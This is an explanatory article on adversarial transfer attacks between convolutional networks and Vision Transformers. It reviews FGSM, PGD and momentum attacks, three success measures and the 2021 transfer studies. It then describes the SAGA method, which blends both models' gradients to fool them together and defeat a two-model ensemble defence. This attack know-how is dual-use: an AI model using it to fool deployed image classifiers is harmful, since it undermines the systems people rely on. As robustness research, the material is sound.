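# Transfer attacks from convolutional networks to Vision Transformers

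## Adversarial examples, transfer, and two kinds of image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label, such as "ostrich" or "school bus". An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. A person who sees the original and changed pictures side by side usually notices no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make such a picture from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They also found that a picture made to fool one network sometimes fooled another that had not been used to make it, an effect called transfer. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one network, called the surrogate model, and then tries the result on another, called the victim model.

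Those first measurements of transfer came from small, non-convolutional networks that read handwritten digits. Changes computed on one network made a second network of a different size misread 26.2% of the digits, and made a network trained on a separate half of the data misread 5.9%. Random noise of about the same strength caused error rates of 2 to 3%. When Szegedy and colleagues scaled the changes up, the error rates from transfer rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new strength still had almost no effect. They had only an early, qualitative impression that changes would also transfer between convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build their features from small local filters slid across the image. The changes did transfer, and within a few years researchers treated this as an established fact.

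The Vision Transformer (ViT), a later kind of classifier, cuts the image into patches and relates them by self-attention, which lets each patch use information from every other. Its design differs enough from a CNN's that transfer from one to the other is not guaranteed.

### The perturbation and its limit

Write x for the clean image, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and L for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for

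$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'\,:\,\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y).$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. All images within ε of x form the "ε-ball" around x (geometrically a box), and the adversarial example is the image in it with the highest loss. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation for its benchmark of transfer attacks. Szegedy and colleagues had instead searched for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label. A fixed ε makes attacks easier to compare because they all have the same limit on how much they can change each pixel.

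Nobody can compute the exact maximum of the loss for a deep network, so every practical attack approximates it. A high loss also does not guarantee a wrong label, so *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the term "candidate adversarial image" until the classifier has misclassified the image.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A digital photograph normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. With ε = 16/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 16 levels, so a value of 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116. Some papers write the budget as a decimal. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) uses ε = 0.031 for the small images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is 7.9 levels, or in effect 8/255. For ImageNet, a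 collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it uses 0.062, in effect 16/255. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found that success against an unseen CNN grew roughly in proportion to ε, so a transfer success rate is hard to interpret without its ε.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why such a small change can affect a classifier's output. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum changes by εmn. For a fixed ε, this change grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even a small ε can change the sum a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave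 linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

### Four ways to compute the change

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, applies this argument directly:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)).$$

The gradient shows how the loss changes with each pixel value, and in a single step the method changes each value by the maximum amount allowed.

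Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM, or the "basic iterative method") takes many small steps of size α and measures the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\},\quad x_0 = x.$$

The clipping pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, adds a random starting point inside the ε-ball:

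$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\right),\quad x_0 = x + u,$$

where each entry of u is a random number between −ε and ε. The symbol Π stands for projection onto the nearest allowed image. Under the maximum norm this is the same operation as clipping, so the random start is what separates PGD from I-FGSM in practice.

The momentum method (MI-FGSM, which Mahmood and colleagues call MIM) adds a memory of earlier gradients:

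$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The running sum g starts at zero. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T for T steps, which keeps the result inside the budget without clipping. With μ = 0, the method is the same as I-FGSM. They got the best transfer near μ = 1, the value at which g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

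The attack that does the most damage to the surrogate often does not do the most damage to other models. Dong and colleagues computed attacks on Inception v3, a CNN, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative methods, then tested the resulting images on other CNNs. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each model misclassified.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 (victim) | ResNet-152 (victim) |
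|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 |

I-FGSM has a perfect success rate against the surrogate but does worse than one-step FGSM against both victims. Across all twelve pairings of the four normally trained CNNs in that study, it transferred worse than FGSM in ten. Kurakin and colleagues had already noticed this tendency and concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against an unseen model. The momentum method made that advice obsolete a year later.

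The usual explanation is overfitting. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and transfer as the test. FGSM uses a single gradient for the whole box and "underfits". I-FGSM climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, and some of those peaks come from irregularities in the surrogate's decision boundary. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) supports this by deriving that, at equal total step size, the multi-step attack relies more than the single-step attack on the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves most sharply.

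A finding by Mądry and colleagues, made for another purpose, is consistent with this. On small image sets, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image and reached almost the same loss nearly every time, at peaks that were far apart and in almost perpendicular directions. So a surrogate seems to have a great many perturbations that raise its loss about equally, and that loss doesn't show which of them would work on a different network. Momentum steadies the search, and successive steps in MI-FGSM point in more similar directions than in I-FGSM. But Dong and colleagues also mention that steadier steps may help simply by producing a perturbation with a larger Euclidean size within the same ε.

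### What the attacker has access to

All four methods need gradients, and computing them requires the model's parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target's parameters and black-box if not. There are two quite different ways to carry out a black-box attack.

A query-based attacker repeatedly sends altered images to the target and adjusts them according to its output, which is either a score for each label or only the final label. The attacker is limited to a certain number of queries. Mahmood and colleagues, for instance, allow 10,000 per image in a test where the target returns only labels. A transfer attacker instead runs a white-box attack on a surrogate and submits the finished image to the target. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, this attacker has no contact with the target before submitting the image.

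A transfer attack can also involve querying the target model. In the attack that Mahmood and colleagues describe, the attacker first uses the target to label a set of training images, then trains a surrogate on those labels. Because this surrogate imitates the target, its adversarial examples should transfer better than those from a model trained independently.

A targeted attack must make the classifier output one chosen wrong label. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts as success, and the formulas above are for this case. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single perturbation can work on most images.

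### Three measures of success

Papers report transfer in at least three ways, and the same experiment gives a different number in each.

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the tested model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. The transfer rate is narrower. For a surrogate i and a victim j, Mahmood and colleagues take m images that both models classify correctly when clean, and compute

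$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\,C_j(A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)) \ne y_k\,\right].$$

Here A_{C_i} is the attack run on the surrogate C_i, C_j is the victim, and the bracket equals 1 when the victim is wrong and 0 otherwise.

In a hypothetical test on 100 clean images, the surrogate classifies 90 correctly and the victim 85, including 80 that both get right. The attacker then uses the surrogate to make an adversarial version of all 100. The victim misclassifies 45 of these, made up of 28 of the 80 that both models had right, 2 of the 5 that only the victim had right, and the 15 that the victim had wrong from the start.

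| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Transfer rate | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Robust accuracy | 55 of 100 | 55% |

Attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% here because both are computed over the same images, but papers can use a different set for each. Mahmood and colleagues compute robust accuracy only over images that the attacked model classified correctly in their clean form, which in this example gives 55 of 85, or 65%. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) use a fourth convention, dividing by the number of adversarial images that fooled the surrogate. If the attack had fooled the surrogate on 70 of the 80 shared images, including all 28 that fooled the victim, the result would be 28 of 70, or 40%. They call this the "fooling rate", an unfortunate name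 because papers on universal perturbations use it for the share of images whose predicted label changes.

Dong and colleagues avoided most of this by using only images that every model in the study classified correctly, so the attack success rate on a victim equals the transfer rate in their tables. Wang and colleagues calculate success over all adversarial images and don't subtract errors the victim would make anyway. In their benchmark, FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16, another CNN, 54.6%. Some of the difference may come from errors VGG-16 would make without the attack.

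### From 224 by 224 pixels to a label

A CNN first processes small patches of the image with filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products, and repeats this at regular steps across the image. AlexNet, the CNN on which Szegedy and colleagues made their ImageNet examples, has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in its first layer and moves them four pixels at a time. The second layer applies 5-by-5 filters to the first layer's output, and the next three layers use 3-by-3 filters.

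Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a value deeper in the network depends on a larger piece of the original picture, called its receptive field. In AlexNet, the receptive field is 11 pixels across after the first layer, 51 after the second and 163 after the fifth, counting the pooling steps in between, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. Three final layers combine everything into 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet category, and the highest score gives the label. Later CNNs such as the ResNets keep the local filters but have far more layers. They also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so the block only has to compute a correction to its input.

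A ViT first cuts the same image into patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, this gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 768 numbers. One learned matrix turns every patch into a vector called a token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It then puts one more token in front, called the class token, which brings the total to 197. The class token doesn't come from any patch and collects information about the whole image.

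The tokens pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in the "B" models that Mahmood and colleagues test and 24 in the "L" models. In each layer the network computes three vectors from every token i: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The token's new content is a weighted average of all the values:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j,\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

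where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The numbers a_ij are the self-attention weights. Several such averages run in parallel, and a small network then processes each token separately. Skip connections run around both steps, as in a ResNet. After the last layer the network computes the 1,000 scores from the class token alone. (The attention weights of all layers can also be multiplied into one map of how much each patch contributes to the output, called attention rollout.)

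In the first layer of a ViT, a patch in the top left corner of an image can affect one in the bottom right, while AlexNet combines information from opposite corners only near the end of the network. Another difference is that a CNN applies the same filter weights to every image, whereas a ViT computes new attention weights for each one.

### Why an attack on one might miss the other

The linear account gives a way to put the expectation in numbers. Suppose the attacker takes one FGSM step on a surrogate with gradient g^s, and the victim has gradient g^v. To a first approximation the victim's loss changes by

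$$\epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g^s_i)\, g^v_i = \epsilon\,(2p - 1)\,\|g^v\|_1.$$

Here p is the share of the victim's gradient, by absolute size, that sits on pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. If p = 1, the transferred attack is as effective as a white-box FGSM step on the victim. If p = 0.5, it is no more effective than random noise. At p = 0.55 it has a tenth of the full effect, which may still change the label if the white-box attack is much stronger than it needs to be.

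There are reasons to think p is close to one half for a CNN and a ViT. The CNN's gradient reaches the pixels through small overlapping filters, so the perturbation takes on a fine texture that suits those filters. The ViT applies one matrix to each whole 16 by 16 block of pixels, and a texture tuned to the CNN's filters can largely cancel out within a block. Whatever remains is then weighted by attention, which depends on the rest of the image, and the CNN's gradient contains no information about that dependence.

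The opposing argument is based on the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because neural networks all come to resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. If so, a CNN and a ViT trained on the same photographs should share weaknesses even though their designs differ. The researchers' own test of this idea gave mixed results. They made adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on two shallow ones, a linear classifier and an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. When the deep network and the shallow one both misclassified an example, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

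## 2021: the first measurements find little transfer

In 2021 several groups made adversarial images using CNNs and tested them on ViTs, then did the reverse. Few of the images fooled the other type of model, and on ImageNet fewer transferred from CNNs to ViTs than from ViTs to CNNs.

Mahmood and colleagues published the fullest set of numbers. They compared ViTs with two kinds of CNN, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiTs). BiTs are large ResNet-type networks pre-trained on a very large image collection and then fine-tuned for a specific task. In a BiT's name, the first number is the number of layers and the second is a multiplier for their width. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used eight models: ViT-B-32, ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-16 (the number is the width of a patch in pixels), a hybrid of a ResNet-50 and a ViT, BiT-50x1, BiT-101x3, ResNet-56 and ResNet-164. For ImageNet they used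 seven: ViT-B-16, two versions of ViT-L-16 that take images 224 and 512 pixels wide, BiT-50x1, BiT-152x4, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

They used 1,000 images for each pair of models. They attacked the surrogate with FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, at about 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 16/255 on ImageNet. They kept only the highest of the three transfer rates. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

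| CNN | ViT | Images | CNN to ViT | ViT to CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-50x1 | ViT-L-16 | CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 42.5 |
| BiT-50x1 | ViT-L-16 (224 pixels) | ImageNet | 8.4 | 40.0 |
| BiT-50x1 | ViT-L-16 (512 pixels) | ImageNet | 11.8 | 34.3 |
| ResNet-56 | ViT-B-16 | CIFAR-10 | 9.0 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | ImageNet | 23.8 | 44.0 |

On ImageNet, the transfer rate averaged 16.8% from CNN to ViT and 34.7% from ViT to CNN across all twelve pairings of a CNN with a ViT. It was usually much higher between similar models. Adversarial images made against ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 86.7% of the time, and those made against ViT-B-16 fooled the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 89.1% of the time.

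In the original matrices, each row is a surrogate and each column is a victim. The caption and the analysis both use this layout, but one sentence of the set-up swaps the two, which would reverse the direction of the finding.

### ViTs were not robust in general

Mahmood and colleagues had already fooled the ViTs with white-box attacks at the same budgets, which ruled out general robustness as the reason few images transferred to them. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a minimal change that causes an error, and APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced every ViT, BiT and ResNet to 0% robust accuracy on all three image sets. Under ordinary PGD and MI-FGSM, no ViT kept more than 5.9%. Only one-step FGSM left much accuracy intact, and the model that resisted it best on CIFAR-10 was a CNN, BiT-101x3, with 85.2%.

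The ViTs didn't hold out well against query-based attacks either. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* reports that RayS, an attack that uses only the model's output labels, left ViT-B-16 with 1.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The best single model in that test, the larger-input ViT-L-16, kept 25.9%. So there were many adversarial images for the ViTs within the budget, but attacks using the CNNs' gradients mostly failed to find them.

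Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that ViTs are more robust than CNNs. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in ε. At ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level, a small ViT had 55.4% robust accuracy after 40 steps of PGD, and a ResNet-50 variant had 28.2%. At ε = 0.01, a sixth of the ImageNet budget in the transfer study, no model they tested kept more than 3.8%. ViTs seem to have had a real advantage against very small changes, but it disappeared at budgets well below those at which Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer.

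Shao and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, which, like a ViT, works on patches but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention. At ε = 0.001 it kept 41.9%, between the ResNet-50 variant and the ViTs. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) also compares these three kinds of architecture.

### What the other groups measured

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) ran eight steps of PGD on 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most one level (ε = 1/255). They paired four ViTs with four BiT ResNets, with both models in a pair pre-trained on the same dataset. They did this for three datasets: standard ImageNet (about 1.3 million images), the larger ImageNet-21k (about 12.8 million) and JFT-300M (300 million).

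In the white-box setting, this tiny budget brought every model below 25% accuracy, from clean accuracies between 71% and 87%. When the same images were given to the other model in the pair, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points in any of the 24 tests. Images crafted on the ViTs lowered ResNet accuracy by 1.4 points on average, and images crafted on the ResNets lowered ViT accuracy by 0.5. The differences are small, but the images crafted on the ViT did more damage in all twelve pairings.

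The study doesn't give transfer rates from one ResNet to another, or from one ViT to another, at the same budget, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from the change of architecture and how much from the small perturbation budget. Transfer success between CNNs grows roughly in proportion to ε, so a low rate at 1/255 is much weaker evidence of a barrier between architectures than a low rate at 16/255.

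Although computed perturbations didn't carry over between the two architectures, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that both misclassified most of ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. A ViT-B/16 trained on standard ImageNet classified 7.0% of these correctly, and a ResNet-101x1 classified 6.3% correctly.

For their transfer test, Shao and colleagues used FGSM with budgets up to 0.1. They chose a one-step attack because earlier work had found that such attacks transfer best, though the momentum method had overturned that finding in 2017. Their heat map of the rates shows the familiar pattern. Images made on CNNs rarely fooled ViTs, images made on ViTs fooled other models more often, and models of similar structure fooled one another easily. At large budgets, images made on ViTs could be stronger than those made on CNNs.

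In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) tested three plain ViTs, several hybrids and three CNNs (ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and VGG-16), using 1,000 ImageNet images that all the models classified correctly. FGSM images again transferred poorly between families. Within a family, transfer became weaker as the models grew. Aldahdooh et al. concluded that adding attention blocks reduces transfer.

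The matrices from Mahmood and colleagues partly support this. On all three image sets, all four CNN surrogates fooled ViT-L-16 less often than ViT-B-16, which has half as many layers. Attacks from ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for example, fooled ViT-B-16 23.8% of the time and ViT-L-16 18.8% of the time. But ViT-L-16's layers are also wider, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of attention blocks. Size made almost no difference to transfer between the two ViTs at 224 pixels, where the rates were 89.1% in one direction and 90.9% in the other.

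### Why ViT images crossed more often

A transfer rate depends on two models, so a difference between the directions can come from the surrogate, the victim or both. Shao and colleagues put it down to the surrogate. In their account, CNNs rely heavily on fine, high-frequency detail, and much of what a CNN learns there is peculiar to that one network. An attack on a CNN exploits this detail and so produces a perturbation that means little to other models. A ViT is less sensitive to it, so an attack on a ViT has to use coarser patterns, to which other models are more likely to respond. (The frequency measurements behind this come up again with the question of shared weaknesses.)

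Aldahdooh and colleagues instead suggest that the cause lies in the victim model, because the perturbations mostly disturb local features and ViTs depend less on those. They took images made by RayS and Square Attack, two query-based methods that don't use gradients, and tested them on other models. Images made on ViTs fooled CNNs much more often than images made on CNNs fooled ViTs. They acknowledge that nobody would attack a real system this way, but the test shows that the asymmetry doesn't come only from how gradients flow back through attention layers.

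Another possible explanation is that CNNs are simply easier to fool, as the white-box results at ε = 0.001 suggest, so images from any surrogate will fool them more often. In the one-step estimate given earlier, an attack does more damage to a victim with a larger gradient, even if the signs of the two gradients agree equally well in both directions. The ImageNet results fit this explanation reasonably well. BiT-152x4 was the CNN that best resisted white-box FGSM, keeping 60.9%, and the one that ViT-B-16 images fooled least often, at 27.4%.

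On CIFAR-10, a model's vulnerability to white-box attacks can't fully explain how often transferred attacks fool it. ResNet-56 kept only 23.0% accuracy under white-box FGSM, while BiT-101x3 kept 85.2%. Yet adversarial images made with ViT-B-16 fooled BiT-101x3 45.0% of the time and ResNet-56 only 13.9%.

The asymmetry also has exceptions. On CIFAR-100, in all six pairings of a plain ViT with an ordinary ResNet, the ResNet images fooled the ViT more often than the reverse. For example, ResNet-164 images fooled ViT-B-16 in 24.5% of cases, while ViT-B-16 images fooled ResNet-164 in 7.5%. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 images fooled the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 slightly more often than the reverse, 26.6% against 23.2%.

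Transfer between two CNNs can also depend on direction. Adversarial images made with ResNet-50 fooled BiT-50x1 55.3% of the time on ImageNet, but those made with BiT-50x1 fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, a wider gap than the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. BiTs seem to have been poor surrogates for almost every model on ImageNet, so they lower the average transfer rate from CNNs to ViTs for reasons that probably have little to do with ViTs.

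### How firm was the barrier between families?

Mahmood and colleagues treated ViTs, BiTs and ResNets as three "genera", with high transfer within each and low transfer between them. They called this a trend, not an absolute rule, and named the two BiTs on ImageNet as an exception. Adversarial images from BiT-50x1 fooled BiT-152x4 only 24.9% of the time, and the reverse rate was 28.0%.

Other results in the transfer matrices also show that any barrier to transfer did not fall neatly between CNNs and transformers. Images made on the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled ViT-B-16, another transformer, 28.0% of the time, about as often as they fooled ResNet-50 (28.4%) and less often than they fooled BiT-50x1 (34.3%). On CIFAR-10, images made on BiT-50x1, a CNN, fooled ViT-B-16 more often (10.9%) than ResNet-56, another CNN (7.0%). Images made on the hybrid model fooled ViT-B-16 58.1% of the time and BiT-50x1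 61.0%.

In theory, a self-attention layer with suitable weights can compute exactly what a convolution computes. Mahmood and colleagues conjectured that trained ViTs don't do this in practice, and supported this with pictures of each model's decision regions, the areas where it returns the same label. They took one image, moved it along the model's gradient on one axis and along random noise on the other, and coloured each point by label. The pictures look very different from family to family, but they cover only one image from each data set. Each model's picture also uses that model's own gradient, so it shows a different slice through the space of images, and two models with similar boundaries could look different.

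#### Pre-training

Most of the 2021 comparisons used models that differed in training data as well as architecture. In the study by Mahmood and colleagues, the ViTs and BiTs were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and the ordinary ResNets were not. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images made on the plain ViTs fooled the BiTs between 42.5% and 62.0% of the time, but the ResNets only between 13.0% and 19.9%. BiTs and ResNets are both CNNs, so shared pre-training is an obvious possible explanation for the gap. But shared pre-training can't be sufficient for high transfer, because adversarial images made on the BiTs fooled the same ViTs at most 20.3% of the time. The ImageNet tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues had the same problem, because the plain ViTs had the extra pre-training and the CNNs did not.

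A small experiment in the supplemental material gets closer to an answer. It uses MI-FGSM to attack ViT-L-16, with surrogates trained on the labels that ViT-L-16 assigns to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

| Surrogate | Robust accuracy of ViT-L-16 (%) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, no pre-training | 92.4 |
| VGG-16 (a CNN) | 84.4 |
| ViT-B-32, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 53.0 |

A ViT surrogate gave the best attack on another ViT when it was pre-trained and the worst, behind even a CNN, when it was not. However, 5,000 small images are very few for training a ViT from scratch, so the surrogate without pre-training may have been a poor classifier, which would make it a poor surrogate for any target.

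In the same set of experiments, a VGG-16 trained on all the CIFAR-10 training images, with labels from the victim, brought ViT-B-16 down to 46.8% robust accuracy. The independently trained ResNets in the main matrix fooled that model less than 10% of the time. The VGG-16 differs from the ResNets in design as well as in labels, so it's hard to say which change mattered, but a CNN could clearly do much better against a ViT than those ResNets did.

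Bhojanapalli and colleagues had the cleanest control, because the two models in each pair were pre-trained on the same data. Transfer stayed close to zero with all three data sets, and adversarial images made on ViTs remained more damaging. Different pre-training therefore can't be the only cause of the asymmetry. Their experiment can't show whether matched data would raise transfer at a larger perturbation budget, because there was almost no transfer to compare at 1/255.

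#### Resolution

A change of input resolution alone can reduce transfer as much as a change of architecture. On ImageNet, adversarial images from ViT-B-16 fooled the 224-pixel version of ViT-L-16 in 89.1% of cases and the 512-pixel version in 39.6%, although both versions have 24 layers and 16-pixel patches. The attacker has to resize a perturbation to pass it between models with different input sizes, and this probably blurs or stretches the fine pattern on which the attack depends.

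#### Training recipe

Shao and colleagues used published models that their designers had tuned separately, reasoning that a common recipe could favour some architectures. This is a fair way to compare models as people use them, but it means that augmentation, training length and much else vary along with the architecture.

A later measurement suggests how much such details can matter. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 again on 5,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16/255, nearly the same budget as before. The table shows both sets of rates, in per cent.

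| Attack and direction | Mahmood and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-50 to ViT-B-16 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| PGD, ViT-B-16 to ResNet-50 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| MI-FGSM, ResNet-50 to ViT-B-16 | 23.8 | 6.2 |
| MI-FGSM, ViT-B-16 to ResNet-50 | 43.4 | 21.6 |

The direction is the same throughout, so the asymmetry for this pair looks solid, but its size is uncertain. The momentum attack's transfer rate from CNN to ViT differs almost fourfold between the two studies, even though they used the same nominal architectures and nearly the same ε. Different training runs could explain this, and so could different attack settings. Yu and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps, while Mahmood and colleagues used ten in their transfer tests. A figure such as 23.8% is therefore best read as applying only to the two networks and the attack used to measure it.

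Yu and colleagues also found weak transfer between some models of the same family. PGD images from ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3, another CNN, only 12.2% of the time. Images from ViT-B/16 fooled VGG-16 slightly more often (17.0%) than they fooled Swin-B (14.0%), a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image.

#### Weak attacks

A low transfer rate can also mean that the attack was weak. Mahmood and colleagues tried to allow for this by reporting the best of three attacks and by limiting PGD and MI-FGSM to ten steps so that the images would not overfit the surrogate. Their white-box runs used 20 steps of ε/20 each. If the transfer runs kept that step size, ten steps could change a pixel by at most ε/2, half the permitted amount, and the iterative attacks were weaker than they needed to be.

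The separate rates for each attack, which the supplemental material gives as robust accuracy, show where the choice of method mattered. Converted to transfer rates on ImageNet, in per cent, some of them are:

| Surrogate and victim | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 53.3 | 57.8 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B-16 to ViT-L-16 (224 pixels) | 59.2 | 63.9 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-B-16 | 22.2 | 7.3 | 23.8 |
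| ViT-B-16 to ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 21.0 | 43.4 |

Between similar models, momentum added about 30 points to the one-step result, but from CNN to ViT it added at most 4.5 points in any of the twelve pairings on ImageNet. Researchers had developed the momentum method by testing on CNNs, and it made perturbations less specific to one CNN without making them much more effective against a ViT. Plain PGD did worse across architectures than a single FGSM step, as one would expect if its extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share.

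The 2021 rates measure how well the standard attacks of the time transferred. Attacks that researchers later designed to cross architectures transferred considerably better. In the same paper, Mahmood and colleagues also made images that fool both kinds of model, using the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which combines the gradients of a CNN and a ViT. Low transfer therefore didn't mean that such images were rare.

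## SAGA: attacking a CNN and a transformer at once

If few adversarial examples transfer between a CNN and a ViT, a defender might protect a system by running one of each. Mahmood and colleagues put numbers on this idea in order to refute it. They took a random-selection ensemble, a defence that sends each input to one of several models chosen at random, and gave it two members, the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 and BiT-152x4. On ImageNet, a white-box momentum attack on the ViT fools it 100% of the time, but the resulting images fool the BiT only 26.3% of the time. The attacker can't know which model will receive the image, so the expected success rate is

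$$\frac{100 + 26.3}{2} = 63.15\%.$$

Adding a second model seems to have raised robust accuracy from 0% to 36.85%. The defence looks even better if the attacker starts from the BiT. Images made on the BiT fool this ViT at most 13.5% of the time, which gives an average robust accuracy of 56.75%.

These figures are for an attacker who uses only one of the two models. A white-box attacker has the parameters of both and can search for an image that raises both losses. The low transfer rates show that an attack on one model rarely produces such an image by accident, but they are very little evidence of how hard it is to find one by searching.

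The earlier one-step estimate suggests that attacking both models at once shouldn't be very hard. In that estimate, a perturbation has 2p − 1 times the full white-box effect on a model, where p is the share of the model's gradient, by size, whose signs the perturbation matches. If the two gradients are unrelated, and the attacker follows both wherever their signs agree and splits the disagreements evenly, then p is about 0.75 for each model, and each suffers half of the full effect. Standard white-box attacks at these budgets bring most of the models to 0% accuracy, so they are probably stronger than necessary, and half of their effect may well be enough.

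### The blended gradient

The Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) makes this split with a weighted sum of the two gradients. It starts from the clean image and repeats one update:

$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \epsilon_s\,\mathrm{sign}\left(G(x^{(i)})\right),\qquad x^{(1)} = x.$$

Here ε_s is the size of one step. The update is the same as in I-FGSM, except that a blended gradient G takes the place of a single model's gradient. For a set K of CNNs and a set V of ViTs,

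$$G = \sum_{k \in K} \alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x} + \sum_{v \in V} \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x}.$$

L_k and L_v are the models' losses on the current image, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The attacker chooses a weight α for each model. The map φ_v comes from the ViT's attention weights and has one entry for every pixel value.

In each step against a pair of models, the attacker runs the current image through both and computes the gradient of each loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker multiplies each gradient by its model's weight, and the ViT's gradient also by φ. The attacker then adds the two, takes the sign of each entry and moves each pixel value by ε_s in that direction. The printed update doesn't include clipping, so the attacker must either clip the result or choose step sizes that add up to no more than ε.

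SAGA uses only the sign of the weighted sum of the two models' gradients, so the ratio of the weights matters but their overall scale doesn't. The ratio matters a lot because one network's gradient can be thousands of times larger than another's. In that case, an unweighted sum has the same sign as the larger gradient almost everywhere, and the attack in effect targets only one model.

### Attention rollout

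Mahmood and colleagues compute φ by attention rollout, a method Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020 for mapping each patch's contribution to the output.

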